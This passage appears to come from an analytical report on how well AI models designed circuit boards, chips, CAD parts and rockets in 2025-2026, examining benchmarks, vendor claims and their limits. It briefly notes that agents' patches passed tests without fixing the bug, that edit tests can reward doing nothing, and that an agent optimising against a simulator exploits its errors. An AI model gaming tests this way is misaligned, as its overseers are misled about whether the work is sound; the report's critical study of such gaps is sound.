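Resistor(name="R_BOTTOM", value="10k", package="0402", P1=FB, P2=GND)
```

Each line creates one component and gives its value, its physical size and the nets its two ends connect to. Both resistors connect to `FB`, the net the regulator monitors. Software turns the code into a schematic for people to read and a KiCad project ready for layout. If a model later changes 45.3k to 4.53k, a reviewer sees a single altered line, whereas in a drawing they would have to spot a moved decimal point among hundreds of symbols.

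Zener is based on Starlark, a simplified form of Python, so models can already use most of its grammar. Engineers can package a group of components as a module and reuse it, much as programmers reuse a function.

Zener modules can include simulations in SPICE, a standard program for calculating how a circuit behaves. One of Ur Rehman's examples is a twin-T notch filter, which removes a single frequency:

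$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi RC}.$$

A model could choose 31.8 kΩ and 100 nF to remove the 50 Hz hum of European mains electricity. If it wrote 10 nF by mistake, the simulation would put the notch at 500 Hz, and the factor of ten would point to the capacitor. Such precise feedback makes the mistake easy to fix. But the model can't learn from the simulation that the customer lives in North America, where mains hum is at 60 Hz.

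### What Claude could do in 2025

Diode and Anthropic began with a small part of the job, producing reference designs. A reference design is a chip together with the supporting parts it needs, and the chip's datasheet (the manufacturer's technical description) may call for a dozen of them. Given a datasheet and a few good Zener examples, Claude drafted a reusable module. Diode's software checked the draft, Claude corrected the serious problems, and a person reviewed the result. The process produced about 250 reference designs in two weeks, which also served as material for improving Claude.

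According to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's article on the project, electrical engineers preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's reference designs to those of earlier versions eight times out of ten. This is a measure of improvement between versions and doesn't establish that the preferred designs were correct.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced nearly all of the Cua-Bench results. It could write useful pieces of schematic as code but couldn't draw a complete circuit with a mouse. This makes it more likely that using the mouse caused the failure, but doesn't prove it, because supporting one chip is much easier than designing a converter with 14 components.

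Designing complete boards was still too hard for earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that the models the company tested a little over a year earlier couldn't reliably lay out a board and struggled to design components that fit together.

Diode's engineers worked around this with a private library, the Registry. Each entry combines a Zener module with a tested piece of layout and manufacturing data, and many entries have already been produced in volume. For a new customer, a model drafts a specification from the early discussions. Claude then searches the Registry, imports suitable blocks and connects them. It writes any blocks that are missing. People integrate the layout and review the design, and an engineer signs off every board. Ur Rehman says this has shortened projects from months to weeks.

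Choosing a proven power supply from the Registry is a tool choice, like calling `generate_bracket`, but deciding which blocks a product needs and whether they will work together is still a design task.

### Finding mistakes before the factory does

Diode has also built an AI reviewer that reads a board's files but can't change them. It compares the schematic with the datasheets, traces nets through the design and inspects the layout. To limit false alarms, it is supposed to report a fault only when it has evidence.

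As a hiring challenge, comma.ai had published a design for a tester of wire harnesses (bundles of cables), with deliberate mistakes in the schematic, layout and firmware. Diode's chief technology officer converted the project to Zener and ran the reviewer with a few prompts. The reviewer found 22 bugs, and the entry won the $1,000 prize.

A planted bug is probably easier to find than a natural one, since somebody chose it as a fair test of a job applicant. The number of bugs found also doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms on a sound board, and an engineer has to investigate every one. Still, the result covers mistakes that the ordinary rule checks weren't built to catch. Ur Rehman presents the reviewer as a second check on an engineer's work and accepts that it can be wrong.

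### Three prototypes from Claude Fable 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs*, a person made a short request for each device, and Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the technical specification, schematic, board layout, firmware and parts list. Diode's staff then assembled the devices, following the model's directions. All three ran without any circuit changes.

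This is the fourth level of freedom. A short request for a speakerphone leaves open how many microphones the device has, how loud it must be and what happens when two people talk at once. The model made those decisions itself when it wrote the specification.

The way it revised the layouts is also informative. On the speakerphone, too many tracks were competing for the same space, so Fable 5.2 moved some signals to other pins of a chip. Suppose eight signals leave a chip in the order 1 to 8 and run straight across to a connector that needs them in the order 8 to 1. Every pair of tracks crosses, which gives

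$$\frac{8 \times 7}{2} = 28$$

crossings, and at each one the two tracks have to be on different layers. Many chips let the firmware choose which pin carries which signal. Reversing the order at the chip then removes all 28 crossings.

The change solves a routing problem by altering the schematic, which a conventional routing program normally can't do because it takes the schematic as fixed. The firmware has to change too, or the device will send each signal to the wrong place. A fixed workflow that finished the schematic before starting the layout would have prevented this change. This is good evidence that a model sometimes needs control of the whole project.

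On the hub, Fable 5.2 redrew paths where connections crossed. It also specified routes and spacing for the USB and Ethernet tracks to keep their signals in time. USB sends data over a pair of tracks that carry opposite versions of the same signal, so the two should arrive together. Signals travel along a typical board at about 150 mm per nanosecond, so a track 5 mm longer than its partner delivers its signal about 33 picoseconds late. That delay hardly matters at 480 megabits per second, when each bit lasts about 2,080 picoseconds, but at 5 gigabits per second it takes up a sixth of each 200-picosecond bit.

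Anthropic's claim that the prototypes needed no fixes covers only their circuitry, so their firmware or cases may still have needed work. Anthropic and Diode had also spent a year improving Claude at this kind of work, so the test favoured Claude.

### How reliable is that?

If Anthropic attempted only these three devices, the formula that gave a lower limit of 74% for GKN's ten successful runs gives

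$$0.05^{1/3} \approx 37\%$$

for three out of three. And if Anthropic chose the three from a larger number of attempts, the true rate could be lower still.

Scores from larger tests are a better guide. On PCB Gym, an internal test of placing components and routing the connections between them, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69%, up from 25% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. That is a very large improvement in five months, at the stage where the 2025 models had failed. If the score is the share of boards completed correctly, Fable 5.2 still gets almost a third of them wrong. A model with a 69% chance on each board would succeed on three in a row about 33% of the time, so the prototypes' perfect record is consistent with the lower test score.

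EEBench tests more of an electrical engineer's work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it advertised that the model could turn a schematic into a fully routed board in KiCad. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, points out that producing a routed board from a schematic is only one of many steps in EEBench's method. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3% on EEBench in September 2026, plus or minus 10 points. Claude Opus 5 did about as well but was slower and more expensive.

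If the margin is a 95% confidence interval, it is about what 80 pass-or-fail tasks would produce. The test could then reliably rank two models only if their scores were far apart. The similarity to Fable 5.2's 69% on PCB Gym is a coincidence, since the two tests use different tasks.

The developers of atopile, which like Zener is a system for describing boards as code, run EEBench. They designed atopile with AI agents in mind, so they benefit if agents look useful. Yet they conclude in their article on GPT-6 Astra that models are still a long way from replacing hardware engineers. Even so, the change is large since 2024, when Posch's publication, Hackaday, examined language models for board design and concluded that an engineer might as well do everything by hand.

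### A synthesizer from an independent user

*Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes a test by a musician who had designed a few simple boards before and had no help from Anthropic or Diode. Svensson asked for a synthesizer module that could play several notes at once, with a display, a filter, an envelope (which shapes how each note starts and fades) and perhaps a reverb. The module had to fit a standard rack, ideally in a width of about 61 mm, and a manufacturer had to be able to make the board.

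After some discussion, Claude produced the design, the software and images of the finished module in about 30 minutes. Svensson's own earlier boards were simpler, but each had taken several evenings. Claude also found the components, which had to come from four suppliers, and wrote a step-by-step assembly guide. The project cost about $200, partly because the manufacturer's minimum order was five boards.

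Some details of the parts weren't documented, so Svensson measured the parts when they arrived, which led to a small revision of the board. The new boards arrived about a week after the order. Svensson soldered the parts, loaded the software and switched the module on, and it worked. The only mishap was a burnt resistor, caused by a multimeter on the wrong setting.

The circuit was fairly easy to design because a ready-made computer module, the Daisy Seed3, performs most of its functions. The rest of the board mainly supplies power and connects the controls. Human engineers also buy such modules when they need only one device, so the Seed3 was a sensible choice. But it makes the synthesizer weak evidence of how well Claude can design harder electronics. Svensson wonders how Claude would manage a purely analogue module, which would have no processor or software.

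The first version needed revision because it depended on a dimension that the supplier never published. No model could have calculated that dimension, and a rule check would have passed the design. A person caught the problem by measuring the parts before ordering the board. A harness could help in a similar way by making the model list every dimension it had assumed.

Svensson also calls the ergonomics "terrible" because the knobs are too close together. The request didn't mention leaving room for fingers. The spacing is tolerable for a module that its owner sets once and leaves alone, but it would be a serious fault in one meant for playing live.

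### Chips

Chip designers have worked in code for decades, so models could take part without anything like Zener. An engineer describes the circuit's behaviour in a language such as Verilog. Synthesis software converts the description into logic gates, and other programs place the gates and route the wires. Because a mistake in a finished chip can cost millions, the chip industry has built stronger checkers than board designers have.

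One of these, static timing analysis, adds up the delays along every path through the chip. In a simplified form, the time left over on a path is

$$\text{slack} = T - (t_{\text{start}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}),$$

where $T$ is the length of a clock cycle, $t_{\text{start}}$ is the time a stored value takes to appear, $t_{\text{logic}}$ is the delay through the gates, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is how early the result must arrive. In a 1 GHz chip a cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds. If the three delays are 80, 870 and 70, the slack is −20, and the path is too slow. The checker reports exactly which path fails and by how much.

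A model could repair this path by using faster gates. If they cut the logic delay by 5%, the slack rises to about +23 picoseconds. But faster gates generally use more power, so if the chip was already at its power limit, the repair would fix the timing but exceed that limit. Meeting several targets together is therefore much harder than improving one number, even when every checker is exact.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and described the improvements as "expert-level". The models also improved existing designs for processor cores that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. OpenAI had a strong interest in presenting its models well, but the work on Jalapeño went into a physical chip, where a mistake would have been expensive for the company.

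Optimising a circuit belongs to the third level of freedom, and having the old version makes the new one much easier to check. A block that adds two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Equivalence-checking software can instead prove that the old and new circuits always give the same answer.

OpenAI has also asked its models to design a RISC-V core from a specification. This is closer to the fourth level, since there is no old circuit to copy and the model has to decide, for example, how many stages each instruction passes through. But, as with the C compiler that Claude's agents wrote, a published standard specifies what the product must do.

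### From a working prototype to a product

OpenAI ran a hardware experiment in the same month as Anthropic. *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* describes OpenAI's work teaching models to support mechanical, electrical and whole-system design. Two members of OpenAI's hardware team used GPT-6 Astra to create a device for talking to Codex, the company's programming agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) reports that the design took less than a week as a side project. Astra worked out what the device should do, chose the components, and designed the case, the board, the user interface and the firmware. People could give the model instructions but could not edit the design directly.

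A contract manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in under a month. The device would still need several rounds of review and changes before production, because Astra hadn't always allowed for tolerances, assembly details or the factory's capabilities.

A prototype can work despite such faults, for example when the fault is in the resistor tolerances. If the model specifies 1% resistors for the regulator with the 45.3 kΩ and 10 kΩ pair, the output will stay between about 3.26 and 3.37 V. With cheaper 5% resistors, it could be anywhere from 3.06 to 3.60 V, and 3.6 V is the limit for many microcontrollers. Most boards would still be close to 3.3 V, so the prototype would almost certainly work, and the problem would appear in only a few boards out of thousands.

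A small batch is unlikely to reveal this kind of fault. If 2% of boards were defective, all five boards in a batch would work with probability $0.98^5$, or about 90%. In a production run of 10,000, the same defect would affect about 200 customers.

At least for small digital devices, designs therefore now fail at a later stage. In 2025 models couldn't reliably produce a finished layout. By November 2026 they had taken several devices through schematic, layout and firmware, and the faults people reported in the synthesizer and OpenAI's device concerned undocumented dimensions, awkward controls and manufacturing requirements. But these are successes that their makers chose to publish, and Fable 5.2's score on PCB Gym suggests that layout still often goes wrong.

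None of Anthropic's three prototypes has been shown to keep working over long use or to meet the standards for commercial certification. They also don't cover analogue precision, high power or radio design, where a board's physical layout affects its behaviour more and the usual rule checks catch fewer mistakes. For a device like the temperature logger, a firm can reasonably let a model produce the first complete board and have its engineers focus on the parts list, the tolerances and measurements of the built board. For a board that controls a motor or a battery charger, an engineer should also check the schematic before anyone applies power, because a schematic error can start a fire.

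## Mechanical and structural design: from drawings to parts that work

The temperature logger also needs a case, with four screw posts that line up with the holes in its circuit board. A 3 mm screw in a 3.4 mm hole can move only 0.2 mm in any direction, so a post 0.5 mm out of place stops the board from fitting. Nobody would notice the mistake in a picture of the case. During 2026, models became much better at producing exact parts when someone had already decided what the part should be. There is less evidence that they can decide this themselves.

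### Why a part that looks right can be useless

The L-shaped steel bracket could fail in several ways that a picture wouldn't reveal. If its leg were 4 mm thick instead of 5 mm, the stress under the 400 N load would rise from 230 to 360 MPa, far above the 235 MPa at which the steel begins to yield. If the bolt holes were the right size but 2 mm too close together, the bracket wouldn't fit over bolts already fixed in the wall. Even a strong bracket with correct dimensions may be impossible to make as drawn. A round milling cutter can't leave a sharp inside corner, and sheet steel can crack if the bend is too tight.

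*CAD-bench*, presented at a 2026 workshop, tests both whether parts look right and whether they work. Its 17 tasks range from a cube to gear trains, and a physics simulation turns the gears in the gearboxes. To check the scoring, the researchers submitted parts with deliberate faults. All the parts below build without an error. The middle column gives a general measure of shape, and the last column gives the full score, which adds tests specific to the part.

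| Faulty part | Shape score | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Flange whose circle of bolt holes is 1 mm too small | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flange with no bolt holes | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| M3 screw with no socket for the key | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| M3 screw with no thread | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Solid bar in place of a gearbox | not measured | 0 |

Even the full score is too high for the first flange. If the circle's diameter is 1 mm too small, each 6.6 mm hole is 0.5 mm out of place, and the flange won't fit over fixed 6 mm studs.

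The next table shows average scores for 19 runs in which a model wrote the CAD code in one go and 32 runs in which an agent could use tools and revise its work.

| Tasks | One attempt (%) | Agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as a cube or ring | 93.0 | 90.6 |
| Hard, such as a flange or spur gear | 58.5 | 76.1 |
| Functional, such as a gearbox | 3.7 | 14.1 |

Language models with tools did better on the hard parts than those without, though the two groups didn't contain the same models. Nearly all agents failed the functional tasks. For the right-angle gearbox, agents produced a CAD model that built in 96.9% of attempts, but their average score for function was 4.0%.

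In simulation, too, models can write commands that run without getting the right answer. In *FEABench* (2025), Mudur and colleagues had models operate COMSOL, a commercial physics simulator. The best method wrote commands that ran 88% of the time, but models rarely reached the right answer.

Manufacturability is the hardest of these properties to check automatically. If a part's code runs and its geometry is valid, the *Text-to-CAD Benchmark* has Gemini 3.1 Pro score whether the part could be made and assembled. However, Gemini may approve a part that a machinist would reject.

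### Copying, editing and designing

"AI CAD" can mean editing a part or designing one from a brief. It can also mean copying, where the language model gets a finished drawing of the bracket with every dimension and builds an exact 3D model from it.

To copy a drawing, the model has to combine several views, work out which line each dimension belongs to, and find a sequence of CAD operations that gives the right solid. But someone has already chosen the part's thickness and checked its strength. Most CAD tests measure copying because it is easy to score by comparing the result with the original.

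### BenchCAD and the limits of overlap

*BenchCAD* (2026) began as a collection of 17,900 CAD programs covering 106 families of industrial parts. In its best-known task, a model sees a part from several angles and writes code to rebuild it. The first version, according to BenchCAD, divides space into small cubes and measures how many the two parts share:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{volume in both parts}}{\text{volume in either part}}.$$

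IoU stands for "intersection over union". Early in 2026, models scored in the low 20s out of 100. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.9% by September.

That is remarkable progress, but small features barely affect overlap. In the 100 × 60 × 5 mm plate with a 6 mm hole in the middle, the hole removes only about 141 mm³ from 30,000 mm³. A model that omits the hole still gets an overlap of 99.5%. If it swaps x and y and puts the hole at (30, 50), the overlap is 99.1%, slightly worse than with no hole. An average of 95.9% can therefore include many parts that don't fit.

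In May, *BenchCAD* described the same weakness in models' output. The outlines were roughly right almost everywhere, but threads and rounded edges were missing and draft angles were zero. A draft angle is a slight taper that lets a moulded part slide out of its mould. A one-degree draft on a wall 50 mm high moves the edge by only 0.9 mm, which hardly shows in a picture, but without it the part may stick.

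The second version, released in October, is harder. It adds parts and assemblies from dimensioned engineering drawings and lets agents use tools (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026, *Parametric CAD Bench v3*). Version 2.1 followed in November with 100 cases. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 out of 1, compared with 0.444 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Stevenson, 2026, *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*).

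Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 on BenchCAD's standard harness and 0.835 on a different one. BenchCAD warns against comparing scores from different harnesses, because each score depends on both the model and the harness. For example, a rival model that scored 0.80 on the standard harness would look worse than Fable 5.2 when compared with the 0.835, but it would be 0.046 ahead when both used the standard harness.

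Subtracting eight points from every Claude Code score wouldn't fix this, because the effect of a harness depends on the model and the task. In their own test, Chen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in mini-swe-agent, a much simpler harness. The model scored 3.1 points higher in Claude Code (95% interval −1.2 to 7.3), so the two harnesses may be equally good. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on engineering drawings, the choice between mini-swe-agent and Google's Antigravity changed the score from 31.1% to 17.5%.

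BenchCAD 2.1 has six kinds of task. Of those Stevenson lists, all but circuit-board wiring involve rebuilding an existing shape, so the score mostly measures how accurately a model can copy a finished design. Because the benchmark compares each result with a reference, a model would lose marks for improving on the original, for example by making a bracket lighter and stronger.

### Does it bolt up?

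CADGenBench, a test from June 2026, handles the missing hole more sensibly. Its 81 tasks are 49 parts to build from drawings and 32 edits, according to HuggingAI4Engineering's *CADGenBench (Inputs)*. Each part has features that mate with something else, such as bolt holes or slots.

CADGenBench's *Metrics* explains the scoring. A part with invalid geometry, such as a gap in its surface, gets zero. For a valid part built from a drawing, the score is

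$$0.4 \times \text{shape} + 0.4 \times \text{interface} + 0.2 \times \text{topology}.$$

Shape measures general similarity, including overlap. Topology compares the number of separate pieces, through-holes and internal voids. Interface measures whether the part would fit the same fixture as the original. Each group of mating features gets the score of its worst member, so three perfect bolt holes don't compensate for a misplaced fourth.

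If the plate's hole is a mating feature, a plate without it scores about 0.45, and a plate with the hole at (30, 50) scores about 0.60. Simple overlap gave both plates 99%. A score of 0.60 still looks high for a plate that can't be bolted to anything, so an engineer choosing a model should ask for the interface score separately.

### The same part as an editable file

Besides an exact shape, engineers usually need a record of how the part was built, with dimensions they can change later. A native CAD file stores this record as a sequence of sketches, extrusions and cuts. CAD-Assistant, an early system, had GPT-4o work on such files by calling FreeCAD, a free CAD program, from Python.

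Parametric CAD Bench v3, from the CAD company gNucleus AI, tests agents on 100 FreeCAD tasks. Forty give the agent an engineering drawing. Thirty give it a written description with dimensions, and the other thirty ask it to build a part from a description and then a changed version. Chen and colleagues score each file for geometry, $g$, and for whether its named dimensions are correct, $s$. The result is the harmonic mean,

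$$r = \frac{2gs}{g+s},$$

which stays low if either score is low. Each wrong or unmeasurable dimension costs a tenth of $s$ when a part has ten or more, so ten failures reduce the whole score to zero.

The results are from 24 September 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2. Both Opus models ran in Claude Code.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | Best of 13 systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from a drawing | 62.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
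| Build from a written description | 49.5 | 50.9 | 55.5 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Build, then change | 36.5 | 39.7 | 44.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Nearly all of Opus 5.5's improvement came from drawings. The gap between 84.7% and 55.5% means that a high score for copying drawings is a poor guide to how a model will do on other CAD work. It doesn't prove that drawings are easier than text, because the three sets contain different parts.

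The written tasks also test only part of design. One describes a plate with diagonal struts and 18 openings and supplies 86 dimensions, which the agent only has to turn into geometry. Of the 13 systems, 9 scored zero, including Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, which had 12 dimensions wrong or impossible to measure. Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right and scored 0.999.

On another part, a connector with a fork at one end, Fable 5.1 again passed all 44 dimension checks, but its geometry score of 0.265 brought the result down to 0.42. A part can have all the right dimensions in the wrong arrangement. Some low scores are probably unfair, though. The geometry score partly depends on how the surface divides into faces, so two identical solids built in different ways can score differently. The dimension check may also miss a correct dimension if the file stores it in an unexpected form.

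GPT-6 Astra averaged about $3.20 and 14 minutes per task, so cost is unlikely to stop anyone from trying. A firm could run the same task several times if it had a good way to tell which result was right.

### Editing is harder to measure and probably harder to do

Most CAD work is changing existing parts, and *BenchCAD* found that models were weakest at this. Edits are also hard to test, because an agent can score well by doing nothing. For example, one plate that needed a hole was already 99.5% similar to the finished part before any edit.

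CADGenBench therefore subtracts what the agent would have scored by handing back the original. If $b$ is the similarity between the original part and the correct edited one, then

$$\text{adjusted shape} = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{shape} - b}{1 - b}\right).$$

The unchanged plate now gets zero for shape. So does a plate with the new hole in the wrong place, because it resembles the target even less. For edits, shape counts for 60% of the total, interface for 30% and topology for 10%. An agent that changes nothing can still score up to 0.4 if the requested edit doesn't change the mating features or the number of holes.

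A CAD file can also produce the right shape but give the wrong one when someone edits it. Suppose two models each design a plate with a hole at its centre. One writes the hole's position as `x = width / 2` and the other writes `x = 50`. The plates are identical at a width of 100 mm, but if an engineer widens them to 120 mm, the first hole moves to the new centre at 60 mm and the second stays at 50 mm. Comparing the original shapes wouldn't reveal this difference. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks for it by changing a part's parameters, and also tests the part's strength and its joints with other parts. It found that models struggled with functional edits and precise assembly.

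The most realistic editing test comes from Autodesk, which makes the CAD program Fusion. McCarthy and Perrett (2026) asked professional designers to record their requests on video, talking, pointing and drawing as they would with a colleague. Other professionals made the edits to check that a person could follow the requests. GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to ten rounds to inspect and refine their work.

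GPT 5.2 did best, but experts judged far fewer of its edits acceptable than the professionals' edits. On one request, GPT 5.2 made exactly the right change, Gemini 3 Pro made the right kind of change but put the wheels in odd places, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing useful. These models date from 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The more important finding for interpreting newer results is that neither geometric measures nor ratings by models that look at images agreed closely with the experts' ratings, though both gave a rough idea of performance. This casts doubt on every automatic score for manufacturability, and on small differences between models in any edit test.

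### Designing from requirements

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields, each with stated goals and limits. The model can't find the answers in a drawing and has to produce a design, such as a controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature or a structure that can carry a given load. Since many designs could work, the checker simulates the model's answer instead of comparing it with a reference. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, but a separate score gives partial credit.

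The best model overall, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time. The table gives the best pass rate in each field, leaving out two models that were tested only on the tasks without images.

| Field | Tasks | Best pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 69.0 |
| Structures | 13 | 50.0 |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 47.2 |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41.2 |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40.0 |
| Operating systems | 8 | 37.5 |
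| Control systems | 18 | 35.2 |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 28.6 |
| Analogue chips | 5 | 0.0 |

The mechanical result comes from only 21 attempts, 6 of which passed, so its exact place in the ranking means little. Guo and colleagues report two general kinds of failure: relying too much on patterns in the text, and handling trade-offs badly.

All the models are from 2024 or early 2025, and EngDesign's main test didn't let them revise their designs after seeing simulation results, so the scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. In *Frontier-Eng*, newer models that could revise against a simulator did improve their designs, but they started from designs that already worked.

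EngDesign also supplies requirements already turned into numbers. Its reviewers rejected or corrected any task with an incomplete description. That is sensible for a test, but it removes a large part of an engineer's job, because customers rarely specify details such as how far a bracket may sag.

### Four rockets

In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, a language model designed parts from a set of requirements, and people built and used them. *Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin for Claude Code that designs large hobby rockets for 3D printing. A person specifies constraints such as the motor. The language model then sets up a design in the flight simulator OpenRocket, generates the CAD parts, and sends them to PrusaSlicer, which prepares files for a 3D printer and estimates each part's weight.

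The weight affects whether the rocket flies straight. Its stability is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the centre of pressure, where the air effectively pushes, divided by the diameter of the body:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{x_{\text{pressure}} - x_{\text{gravity}}}{d},$$

with both positions measured from the nose. Pak and colleagues aim for 1.00 to 1.25. A less stable rocket may tumble, and a more stable one turns into the wind.

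Suppose a 1.5 kg rocket is 75 mm wide, with its centre of gravity 900 mm from the nose and its centre of pressure at 990 mm. Its stability margin is 1.2 body widths. If the printed fins, centred 1,200 mm from the nose, come out 100 g heavier than planned, the centre of gravity moves back to about 919 mm and the margin drops to 0.95. The rocket would then be outside the safe range even if every dimension matched the drawing. The agent can catch this before printing because the slicer's weight estimate goes back into the flight simulation.

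Pak and colleagues deliberately leave these calculations to conventional software. They cite an earlier test, RocketBench, in which models made reasonable first designs but were worse than human experts at using simulation results to improve them. GKN Aerospace made a similar choice for its jet engine loads, but the shape of its part was already fixed, whereas RocketSmith's model also has to help decide the shape.

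The team printed four rockets, inspected them by hand and launched them. All four flew stably, and two could fly again afterwards. On flights recorded by an altimeter, the rockets reached 80% of the predicted height.

This is better evidence of working design than any score for matching a reference, since the rockets had to hold together under real forces. But there were only four flights, and experienced rocket builders chose the constraints and inspected the parts. The shape of a rocket is also well understood, and OpenRocket has a database of standard components, so the model had far fewer decisions to make than the bracket's designer. The 20% shortfall in altitude is a reason for caution about using simulators to check designs, because an agent that optimises a design in a simulator will also exploit the simulator's errors.

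### What kind of feedback helps with geometry?

RocketSmith generates its parts with CADSmith, which shows why agents do better working from exact measurements than from looking at their own work. CADSmith's inner loop returns errors when the CAD code fails to run. Its outer loop measures the finished solid, including its overall dimensions and volume, and returns the numbers along with a separate model's assessment based on pictures.

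Pak and colleagues report that, on 100 test requests, the share of programs that ran rose only from 95% to 100%. The average distance between the surfaces of the generated and correct parts fell by a factor of 38, from 28.37 to 0.74. Because nearly all the code already ran, most of the improvement came from fixing parts that were valid but had the wrong shape or size.

This works only when someone has supplied the correct numbers. For a part designed from a loose brief, the agent can confirm that the leg is 5 mm thick, but it needs a stress analysis to find out whether 5 mm is enough.

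### What people have made with it

Individual users report mixed results. In July 2026 Lee Hutchinson, who isn't a mechanical engineer, had language models design a case for a digital clock in Fusion. *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?* (Scheffers, 2026) describes the case as "somewhat-successfully" designed. Four months later Claude Fable 5.2 modelled printable cases for the speakerphone and the other two prototypes it designed for Diode Computers, keeping track of clearances, antenna position and the fit between board and case. The second project had expert partners and a newer model, so the difference between the two is weak evidence of how fast ordinary users' results are improving.

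Stevenson, who has covered 3D printing since 2007, expects that making brackets, adapters, cases and replacement parts from a description or a sketch will soon be routine. In this forecast, the hard part will be explaining exactly what you want and checking that the result is fit for purpose. The forecast seems likely to hold for parts that waste only a few hours of printing and a little plastic if they fail, because the owner can try the part and ask for another.

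## Is a design that passes its tests good enough to use?

If a printed adapter doesn't fit, its owner loses an afternoon, but somebody has to decide whether a steel bracket is good enough before it holds a 40 kg loudspeaker above theatre seats. They could apply three different standards: the design passes its checker, a professional accepts it as finished work, or a person or company takes responsibility for what happens once people use it.

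A bracket designed by a model has a leg 7 mm thick and passes the stress check, at 118 MPa against a limit of 120 MPa. An experienced fabricator would probably still send it back, because steel plate usually comes in 6 mm and 8 mm. The workshop would have to mill 8 mm plate down to 7 mm and charge more for a weaker bracket. An 8 mm leg satisfies the fabricator and lowers the stress to 90 MPa. The theatre still can't hang the loudspeaker until someone confirms the load, the steel and the wall, and accepts responsibility if the loudspeaker falls.

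### Would the project's maintainers accept the code?

The gap between the first two standards is easiest to measure in software, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to merge. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches people had written.

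The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a professional's verdict is rather noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

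The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written. The Decoder points out that many patches were rejected for the first reason, not for their style. The tests had missed the bug. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and had only quality problems.

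The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, and thinks better prompting would fix many of the faults. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were also small, and a larger change gives a reviewer more to object to. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier study of 18 tasks, which used one model and had METR's own staff as reviewers.

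No model from 2026 was tested. The gap has probably narrowed, but on Senior SWE-Bench about a third of the best model's correct solutions still fell short on quality.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI notes that this can happen with tests from real projects, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little here, since the maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

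### Freelance projects that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index applies the second standard to whole projects. It contains 240 real freelance jobs in 23 fields, including architecture, software and video animation, totaling over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which created the test with the Center for AI Safety, says the median job took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

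| Model | Date | Automation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3 |

The July scores are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores are from Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5.2, as relayed in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), and Anthropic has a product to sell. Even with some allowance for that, the best score has risen about sixteenfold in 13 months.

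Better harnesses account for part of the rise. In the July tests, agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5's first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the projects. It would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the rest, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

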